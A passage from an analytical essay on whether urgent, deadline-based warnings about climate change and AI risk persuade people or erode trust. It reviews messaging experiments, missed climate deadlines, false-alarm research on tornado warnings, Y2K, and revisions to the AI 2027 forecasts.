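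Experts aren't good at predicting these results. In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. That is reason enough to be somewhat suspicious of confident claims that alarm will mobilise people or paralyse them.

### The word "emergency", and deadlines

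A campaigner could also keep the facts the same and change only the label, rather than describe frightening consequences at length as the gloomy intervention did. *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) tested this with news stories in the form of tweets. Some participants read about "climate change", others about a "climate crisis" or a "climate emergency". The stories also varied in whether they covered the effects of climate change, actions against it or both.

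Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the label made no difference to fear, hope, belief that collective action could work, support for policies or intended political action. But "emergency" slightly reduced how credible and newsworthy people found the story. Feldman told Grist that the researchers were "pretty surprised" by how small the terms' effects were.

The subject of the story mattered more than its wording. Among the 2,333 participants in the study, New Statesman (2021) reported, those who read about the effects of climate change were more afraid, and less convinced that action could help, than those who read about climate action. Critics of urgent appeals worry about this combination, but it came from what the stories described, and replacing "emergency" with a calmer word wouldn't have prevented it.

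By 2021 most participants had probably heard "climate crisis" many times, which may have dulled its effect. "AI emergency" is less familiar and might have more impact. The small loss of credibility was also for a news story, and readers may judge journalists differently from campaigners, whom they expect to be alarmed.

Neither experiment tested a deadline. A good test would give two groups the same warning and the same request, but tell only one group that action must come before a certain date. Health researchers have varied how soon a harm arrives, as in the trial on heavy drinking, but telling drinkers that the harm will come soon doesn't tell them that quitting will be useless after a certain date.

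Several interventions in the 63-country tournament contained elements of a short-window appeal. In one, people imagined writing to themselves from 2030, when it would be clear whether the world had acted fast enough. This raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. Another, about successful campaigns, described "a window of opportunity" that was still open. A third, which appealed to patriotism, included the sentence "The time to act is now" and was among the five that increased tree planting after the adjustment for time.

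So language about time doesn't always put people off. But each of these interventions combined it with something else, such as a writing exercise or an appeal to national pride, and nobody can tell how much the urgency contributed. All three also presented the problem as one that people could still solve, so they give only limited support to advocates who say that the chance to act is about to vanish.

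### What an hour about extinction did to an audience

Evidence on AI messages is thinner. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

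Both surveys asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both, the mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 percentage points wide, so the median could hardly move by less.

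People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers about the fate of humanity, after only an hour. This could be because they understood the argument or because the speaker was fluent.

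The audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Their median answer at the start was 50%, ten times the 5% AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not ask researchers to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unconvinced, the results overstate how persuasive the event was.

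The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how much answers would have changed after an hour of general discussion about AI. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which is another reason for caution. The study is reasonably good evidence that a stark message need not repel a willing audience. It provides no evidence about deadlines, because the book's argument doesn't depend on a date. The surveys also didn't ask what anyone intended to do.

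### Extinction compared with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about several AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children showed the greatest potential to mobilise the public, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Two of the researchers work on AI safety at the Seismic Foundation, so they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

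Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death; they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic; and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has experienced a superintelligence. The researchers also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

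The explanation about death is the weakest of the three. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. Tannenbaum's team tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals, using 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and found no support for them. Those messages concerned dangers such as smoking, where a listener can avoid the threatened death by giving something up. People might respond differently to a warning that everyone will die whatever they do, but low efficacy would explain that response at least as well as fear of death.

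The test compared topics rather than degrees of urgency, so it doesn't show whether a campaigner who is determined to talk about extinction should add a date. It also came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave people something more concrete to picture when they hear that AI might escape control.

A message that mobilises more people may mobilise them for a different law. Parents worried about chatbots might demand age limits, and workers worried about their jobs might want retraining or restrictions on automation. The Seismic researchers expect these concerns to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for broader safety measures. That is plausible, but an advocate who expects superintelligence in 2027 can't wait long for it.

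Some evidence links belief in AI's danger to support for drastic measures. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to favour both slowing its development and banning some kinds of advanced AI, as were people who trusted the government more. Because this was a survey, not an experiment, it doesn't prove that frightening people would make them support a ban. If trust in government does increase support for regulation, advocates who insist that every institution has failed may be undermining their own case for a law.

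### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often object that existential-risk campaigns distract people from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, showing people different portrayals of AI risk, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by universities in Zurich. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

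Stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which they still ranked higher. For individual listeners, this is strong evidence against the distraction theory, since people evidently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two.

Institutions do have fixed amounts of some resources, such as a legislature's committee hours or a foundation's budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

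That claim needs evidence of its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of it, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The first step may reverse cause and effect. ChatGPT could have attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed could have made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did bring in more money, that alone would not show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

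Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about after reading, without asking them to stop doing anything. The short-window appeals from Jurkovic and PauseAI do ask some people to leave other work, so if the appeals succeed, crowding out is the intended result. The loss depends on what those people would otherwise have done, which experiments on readers' concerns can't measure.

### After the first day

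In about four-fifths of the fear-appeal samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day people received the message. Another 27 samples had a gap of more than two weeks, and their effects were no weaker on average (0.35 where the message mentioned death and 0.46 where it did not). Fear appeals about health can therefore still have some effect after two weeks. The meta-analysis groups all delays longer than 14 days together, so it can't show how much of the effect remains after six months.

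The studies of gloomy climate messages and the Harvard talk measured only immediate effects. Participants in the 63-country climate tournament answered questions and planted trees in the same sitting, and the Harvard audience filled in the second survey at the end of the evening. These results do not show whether a campaign could keep supporters calling legislators through a two-year session.

The effects of repetition are also unclear. As Axios noted when reporting Feldman and Hart's results, years of "emergency" language might gradually build support for action or might make some audiences disengage. One brief exposure can't distinguish between these, nor can it show how trust, the least studied of the four outcomes, changes over time. The word "emergency" made the news stories slightly less credible straight away, before events could show whether it was accurate.

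## What happens to trust when a deadline passes

Climate campaigners have been announcing dated deadlines for about twenty years, and several have passed. Critics expect this to produce a *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond less to a warning because the events predicted in earlier ones never happened. Testing this against the history of climate campaigns requires establishing what the campaigners predicted, which is difficult because the predictions often changed as people repeated them.

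### A hundred months, then three years

On 1 August 2008, Andrew Simms of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, said that the world had 100 months left to avoid runaway climate change. The foundation and its partners put a countdown clock online, due to reach zero in December 2016.

Carbon Brief's *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012) explains how campaigners calculated their 100-month deadline. They started from a 2006 estimate that the world would probably miss its target of limiting warming to 2°C if greenhouse gases in the atmosphere passed 400 parts per million. They took the concentration in 2007, assumed that emissions would grow by 3.3% a year, and added an allowance for the gases that warming itself releases. Published estimates of that allowance ranged from 19 to 200 parts per million by 2100, and the campaigners used 19. On these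 assumptions, the atmosphere would reach the limit in 100 months.

Simms later wrote in the New Weather Institute's *'A cat in hell's chance'* (2017) that after the 100 months, it would no longer be "likely" that warming would stay below 2°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. So the campaign could have made the accurate but less dramatic claim that the chance of meeting the target would soon drop below two in three.

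Its public language was much stronger. In the 2008 newspaper article that launched the campaign, quoted in Tax Research UK's *100 months to save the world*, Simms wrote that the world "could reach a tipping point for the beginnings of runaway climate change". He added "if we are lucky", meaning it might come sooner. Common Dreams (2008) quoted the campaign's website as stating that when the clock stopped "we'll be beyond the climate's tipping point, the point of no return". By 2012 Carbon Brief quoted the same sentence with "could be", so either the campaigners had softened it or Common Dreams had misquoted it.

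In the week the clock stopped, the geographer Mike Hulme asked whether the world had averted disaster "and how would we know?" He was sure that the climate had not passed a tipping point that week (*Deadline-ism*, 2016). A month later, Simms conceded that nobody knows exactly where the line lies (*Crossing the Carbon Rubicon*, 2017). But he had also polled climate scientists for The Guardian, and none thought the world likely to meet the 2°C target (*A cat in hell's chance*, republished by The Real News Network).

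So the prediction looks roughly right to someone who remembers the calculation but plainly wrong to someone who remembers the website. Listeners judge the version they heard, and far more people hear a slogan than read the calculation behind it, though a campaigner may find it convenient to always have a version to defend.

Hulme noticed that new deadlines were already replacing the old one, and another arrived within months. In June 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN's climate negotiations, and five co-authors published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in the journal *Nature*. They based their argument on the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a given level. Every year of high emissions uses up some of the budget, so a later peak requires steeper cuts. Rahmstorf and Levermann's *Why global emissions must peak by 2020* (2017), co-written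 by one of the six, had argued the same month that staying well below 2°C was realistic only if emissions peaked by 2020.

The essay was about what the world had to do by 2020 to keep the Paris climate agreement's targets within reach. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *These experts say we have three years to save the planet* (2017) presented this as a deadline for saving the planet, though it went on to specify "the worst effects of climate change".

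Three years after the essay, Jesse Reynolds, a specialist in environmental law, reviewed its targets in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) and found that the world had met none of the specific ones he could check. The target for renewables was 30% of the world's electricity, and the latest figure was 26.4%. For electric cars, the target was 15% of new sales, and the actual share was 2.6%. For climate finance, it was $1 trillion a year, and the 2018 total was $546 billion.

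Yet emissions did fall in 2020, as the authors had said they must. They fell because the coronavirus had shut down much of the economy, but someone who checked only the headline goal would have recorded a success. Emissions then rebounded, as Reynolds expected.

### How a range became "12 years"

The most famous climate deadline came from the IPCC, which concluded in an October 2018 report that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate.

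In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Myles Allen (2019), one of the report's lead authors, gives the figures behind that range. His best estimate was that the world had warmed by 1°C and was warming by slightly more than 0.2°C a decade, so the remaining 0.5°C would take more than two decades, until around 2040. But warming might already have reached 1.2°C and be running at 0.25°C a decade, in which case the remaining 0.3°C would take 12 years. "Twelve years" was therefore the early end of a range of 12 to 34 years.

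Another possible source of the number is a set of IPCC scenarios with between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. In these scenarios, the world roughly halved its emissions by 2030. Some campaigners took this to mean that there were 12 years to act. Allen replied that it meant acting immediately, with no guarantee of success even then.

The conditions disappeared one at a time:

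1. The IPCC gave a range of dates, a likelihood and an assumption about the rate of warming.
2. The opening sentence of the report in The Guardian (2018) kept the 1.5°C limit but gave only "a dozen years" to stay within it.
3. The headline, on Watts (2018), *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*, left out 1.5°C as well.
4. The American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, quoted in Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019), said the world was "gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change".

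The claim could change along this chain without anyone lying, because a headline has no room for a probability range and a politician is entitled to some exaggeration. But the public can check the final statement in 2030, which it could never have done with the original. Allen expected that an extra quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, who would be taxpayers by 2030. "And what will they think then?" he asked. Nobody can answer yet, because 2030 is still more than three years away.

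### The case against climate deadlines

Asayama, Bellamy, Hulme and two colleagues made the fullest argument against such slogans in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019).

Asayama and colleagues first argue that a climate deadline is artificial. In 1992 governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed danger as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, and others converted the budget into the time left before it runs out. Asayama and colleagues understand the appeal, since most people find a countdown more meaningful than a figure in gigatonnes. But they expect the effects of climate change to be intermittent, slow and gradual, whereas a deadline suggests a sudden change when time runs out.

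Their next premise is that politicians can move an artificial deadline instead of meeting it. They could let warming pass 1.5°C for a while and count only the date when it comes back down. They could also try solar geoengineering, which reflects sunlight away from the Earth. This would hold the temperature down without cutting emissions, but someone would still have to remove the carbon from the air later. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who were short of time borrowed more without properly weighing the consequences.

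They also think a deadline narrows what counts as success. Governments will favour policies that meet the target, and pay less attention to whether those policies are fair or sustainable. And because a call for emergency action doesn't specify the action, people with other aims can use it, perhaps to justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government.

Asayama and colleagues also argue that alarm appeals mainly to people who are already worried and alienates others, which makes lasting agreement between parties harder. They warn that when the expected disaster fails to arrive, the public may become cynical about climate science itself. Because scientists would then lose trust over a claim they never made, Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to publicly reject the 12-year slogan.

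The claim that there is no cliff is the best supported of these, and even defenders of the slogan accept it. But it is also the hardest to apply to AI, because people who think a superintelligent system could take control permanently believe in a point of no return, even if they can't say when it will come.

The other premises are predictions about behaviour, and the evidence for them is uneven. In the climate experiment in 63 countries, a gloomy message lowered support for policy among the less convinced, which is some evidence for the worry about alienating people. Asayama and colleagues give no measurements for the warning about cynicism and say only that it "might" happen.

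### The case for them

Wagner and Samaras (2019), in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the deadline "entirely wrong, and oh so right". They agree that the world won't end in 2030. But cars stay on the road for many years and power plants for decades, so a government that wants much lower emissions in 2030 has to change what people build well before then. A deadline ten or twelve years away focuses attention and still leaves time for the changes to take effect.

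This defence depends on how much time the deadline leaves. It works for a date that leaves time to replace a fleet of cars, but it gives much less support to an appeal like Jurkovic's, which leaves 6 to 12 months to secure a pause or a law, because few institutions can do much in that time.

Others have defended deadlines on political grounds. Joe Smith of the Open University signed an open letter at the halfway point of the 100 months, although he told Carbon Brief that he didn't think science could date a critical threshold. He considered any definition of dangerous climate change a political act, and thought urgency belonged in politics once scientists had assessed the risk.

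The strongest evidence on this side comes from the period after October 2018, when school strikes spread around the world and new protest groups made the 12 years one of their main slogans. Allen, who had criticised the slogan, told the strikers in *COP26* (2021) that they seemed to have made more impact in a couple of years than he had in three decades. Climate researcher Archer-Nicholls told Physics World that he had stayed away from Extinction Rebellion partly because of "alarmist misinformation". He still thought the group had shifted the debate more in two weeks than official discussions had in his ten years of research.

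It is unclear how much of this the deadline caused. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC published its report, so the 12-year deadline did not start the movement. The slogan may have helped the movement grow. Equally, a movement that was already growing may have adopted the slogan, and the same people might have marched under "act now" instead.

### Did people stop believing?

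Reynolds argues that missed deadlines give opponents an effective weapon and leave supporters despondent. His examples include Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and Al Gore's 2006 warning that the world had ten years before a point of no return. These examples show that environmentalists have missed dates and that critics remember them, but not how many people changed their minds as a result.

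The 100-month clock stopped in December 2016, and the largest climate protests in history began about two years later. This is evidence against the strong claim that one expired deadline badly damages trust in climate warnings generally. But many of the strikers had been small children when the clock started in 2008 and had probably never heard of it, and a deadline that hardly anyone remembers can't reduce trust much.

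Ordinary polls of public concern can't show how a passed deadline affects trust, because heatwaves, elections and recessions also change the answers. A good test would compare people who remembered the date with similar people who had never heard of it, measuring both groups' trust before and after it passed. Weather warnings come much closer to providing such a test, because forecasters issue thousands of them, each comes true or fails within hours, and some places get many more false alarms than others.

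### False alarms and tornadoes

In the experiments collected in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz typically threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called it off, and threatened them again. They reacted less fearfully to the new threat. The experiments clearly show that cancelling one threat can weaken the effect of the next, but feeling fear in a laboratory is very different from deciding whether to take shelter.

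The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of tornado warnings that no tornado follows. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas of the United States with different ratios, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

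Those effects are large, but casualty figures don't show what people did when they heard the warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people, contacting each within a month of a tornado or a warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The team estimated that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

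About 65% of the same people rated false alarms as very rare in their area, although most of the counties had false alarm ratios above 50%. These ratings did not predict what people did, so if false alarms do change behaviour, it is apparently not because people consciously decide that forecasters are unreliable. Only 11% of the households the team tried to reach took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

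Larger surveys have found otherwise. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to act. Trainor's team also lists earlier studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. According to *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper on bushfire warnings, disaster theorists regard "warning fatigue" as a myth.

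These studies suggest that repeated false alarms can weaken the response to tornado warnings, but that people tolerate many of them. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and many people still take shelter. False alarms can also make people respond later. After a series of false siren alerts in the town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus, in *Crying wolf in an age of alarms*, that if she heard the siren now, she would panic briefly and then wait to find out whether it was real.

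The 75% false-alarm rate for tornado warnings should give campaigners only limited comfort, because one warning in four is still right and people in Oklahoma know what a tornado does to a street. Someone who warns of human extinction can never point to a time when it happened, so the public hears only the false alarms. The tornado studies can't show how long people will tolerate a warning that never comes true.

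People's beliefs about why a warning was wrong also seem to matter. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35% described one that nobody should have given. Some in the second group mentioned lies. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that one false alarm usually won't reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands why it happened. Repeated false alarms do more damage, though explanations can make people more willing to accept them.

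### Why it helps to state a probability

Forecasters could cut false alarms by warning only when they are more confident, but then they would miss more disasters. LeClerc and Joslyn tested that trade-off in an experiment with about 350 students, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015).

The students played managers deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice over 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. LeClerc and Joslyn varied how cautious the aid was, and showed some students the probability of frost along with the advice. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

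| Chance of frost at which the aid advised salting | Advice that proved a false alarm | Freezing nights with no warning | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice with probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The best possible advice, in the 20% row, was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. When a disaster would do much more harm than the precaution, a sensible forecaster will raise many false alarms, and one who never does is probably warning too rarely. For an outcome as bad as extinction, warning would be rational at a far lower probability. A string of warnings that didn't come true is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, as long as each warning said only that something could happen.

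Trust was lowest where false alarms were most common, but this cry-wolf effect was moderate. Reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to trust or to how closely students followed the advice. Adding the probability worked better, since students who saw it made better decisions, followed good advice more closely and trusted the forecasts somewhat more. Still, no group's average trust reached the midpoint of the scale.

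A stated probability helps listeners calculate how much less to trust a campaigner when a predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks a campaigner is equally likely to be a good forecaster or an alarmist whose predicted disasters have only a 1% chance of happening. The campaigner gives a 90% chance of disaster this year, and nothing happens. A quiet year had a 10% chance if the campaigner is a good forecaster and a 99% chance if the campaigner is an alarmist. By Bayes' rule, the listener's confidence that the campaigner is a good forecaster should fall from 50% to about 9%.

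If the campaigner had said 20%, a year without a disaster would have been the expected result anyway, so confidence should fall only to about 45%. After five such warnings with no disaster, it should fall to about 26%. Stating a probability therefore reduces the trust lost over one missed date, but trust should still keep falling if the misses continue.

Stating a probability can also discourage people from acting when they should. In an earlier round of the road-salting task, students who saw a chance of frost between 17% and 23%, just enough to justify salting, salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, because one in five sounded like a risk worth taking. Giving the recommendation together with the probability reduced mistakes overall, so a campaigner would probably do better to say "there may be only a 20% chance, and that is high enough to act on" than to give only the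 number.

### The disaster that didn't happen

All these calculations assume that the warning didn't change the outcome. The year-2000 computer bug is the standard example of a warning that did. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would treat 2000 as 1900. Through the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

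The bug was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch programs fail. They missed some faults, including one at a hospital in Sheffield, where a computer gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

It is harder to say whether the Y2K repairs were worth all the money. Italy started late and spent much less than the United States, but it also had little trouble. Sceptics took this as proof of waste. Defenders replied that countries like Italy depended less on old computer systems and benefited from repairs that software makers had already paid for elsewhere. Both explanations are reasonable, and the uneventful New Year is consistent with both.

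In the earlier calculation, a repair that works makes a quiet year almost certain whether or not the forecaster was any good. The quiet year is then almost no evidence about the forecaster, so a listener's trust should stay where it was. The listener has to rely on other evidence, such as tests made before the date or what happened in comparable places that ignored the warning.

Advocates should therefore lose a lot of trust when they were confident that the disaster itself would happen by a certain date, it didn't, and nobody took the action that was supposed to prevent it. Ehrlich's prediction came close to this, since he expected mass starvation whatever anyone did. Advocates should lose even more trust if they then announce a new date without explaining what was wrong with the old one.

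The loss of trust should be small if the advocate gave a modest probability and has a reasonable record across many forecasts. And if the date was a deadline for action, nobody should expect the disaster to arrive that day. The 2017 essay in *Nature* warned that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions didn't fall by 2020. An ordinary-looking 2021 wasn't evidence against that warning, but meeting the goals later without extraordinary effort would be.

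Real listeners often won't be so careful, especially if they heard "three years to save the planet". Advocates can't control every headline, but they can include the condition in the shortest version of the claim and correct supporters who leave it out.

An AI pause would be harder to judge afterwards than the Y2K repairs. If governments stopped the development of superintelligence and no catastrophe followed, advocates would say the pause had worked and opponents would say there had never been any danger. Programmers could check for the Y2K bug by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody could run a similar test on a system that had not been built. The best substitute would be evidence from weaker systems, gathered and published before the pause began, because evidence that advocates produced later would look like an excuse.

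## How AI warnings have held up, and what that has done to trust

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who shares the worry about AI, raised the cry-wolf problem in 2023, soon after the pause letter and the extinction statement made AI risk famous. He told fellow advocates that their efforts "may have been too successful too soon". The public was hearing that the danger was close, but he thought AI that could cause extinction was probably more than ten years away, and possibly 20 or 30.

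He asked them to imagine a 2028 in which AI has brought benefits and a good deal of ordinary harm, but nothing near a catastrophe. The scientists and politicians who spoke up in 2023 look silly, much as *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book about exhausting the planet's resources, now looks silly to many people. In this scenario the real danger is only beginning, so advocates need the help of those same leaders, who will then be least willing to risk embarrassment again.

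Ó hÉigeartaigh thought such early support might turn out to be necessary, so he didn't conclude that advocates should have kept quiet. He wanted them to say openly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade, but that the work has to start now because the work is slow and the danger could come sooner. He also advised them not to assume they had won the argument, and to think about what would happen to politicians who had backed them. He wanted them to work with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and who he thought would probably look right in five years. Both groups wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and legal liability for the companies.

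One reader replied that few people would remember 2023 as a false alarm, even if the most powerful AI was decades away, because AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader expected the opposite, because years of useful products without a disaster would make AI look harmless.

By December 2026, each of them had been right for a time. In late 2025, White House officials declared the warnings refuted because of one disappointing product. Within a year, rapid progress and several alarming incidents had made the warnings more prominent than ever. The scenario Ó hÉigeartaigh feared most remains untested, because it requires dangerous AI to take a long time to arrive, and progress since 2023 has made that look less likely.

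### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the AI forecast that critics are most likely to check. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and many took the title as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027.

The authors did consider 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of that year is only 30%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

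The title also came from a forecast that had changed by publication. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was never as early as 2027 during the project, and it was 2031 at publication.

These dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group published in January 2026 to correct press reports. The table also includes the group's April 2026 update, in which both authors moved their median forecasts about a year and a half earlier. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

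| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo explained in November 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland's change in July came partly from corrections the group had made to its own model.

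The reversal in April 2026 came mostly from evidence about *time horizons*. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After new models and a revised test, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months.

He also lowered his estimate of how capable AI must be to fully automate coding. He had thought it would need to reliably do tasks that take a person three years, but now thought one year was enough, because one new model had impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

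The group revised its forecast again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, though that confidence lasted less than three months.

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help. In August, even the most aggressive of their models had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

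All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, under the more demanding definition in the table, would arrive before 2028.

The group deserves some credit for publishing its changes of mind, with dates and reasons, when many forecasters quietly drop their old numbers. But if an event happens after a model gave it less than a 4% chance, the model was probably overconfident. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this, and had only preliminary ideas about what had gone wrong. They also said that they had published quickly because the subject was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusions. A policymaker therefore has good reason to take the November forecast seriously without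 treating 2027 as settled.

Mowshowitz thought the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat below 50%. He also thought many people who revised their timelines in November were belatedly correcting mistakes, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

### What the public heard

The January 2026 press coverage shows how much of this detail reached ordinary readers. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opened by saying that a leading expert had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo's team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s rather than in 2027, and had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

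AI Futures Project objected when several other outlets made similar comparisons. Reporters had compared the old most likely year with the output of a new model, which used Lifland's assumptions by default, and presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had slipped by about two and a half years since publication, which is still a substantial change for nine months.

The group shares some of the blame, and it admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. The scenario's first page originally explained in a footnote that its medians were later than 2027, and the group did not say so plainly in the main text until November 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that uncertainty is hard to communicate through the media, and it must be even harder when the title is a year.

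In the summer of 2025, one critic predicted how people would react to the *AI 2027* scenario if 2027 passed quietly. The critic thought most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either nothing to worry about or a certainty, so they would either forget the scenario or use its failure to dismiss every other warning. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short.

Anyone who took the title "AI 2027" for a confident forecast in 2025 misunderstood it. By November 2026 that reading was roughly correct, because its authors now thought the decisive research breakthrough would probably come in 2027. If the breakthrough doesn't come that year and nobody has slowed development, critics can fairly call the November 2026 forecast a failure, but not the April 2025 medians. The failure would be only moderate for anyone who put the chance near 50%.

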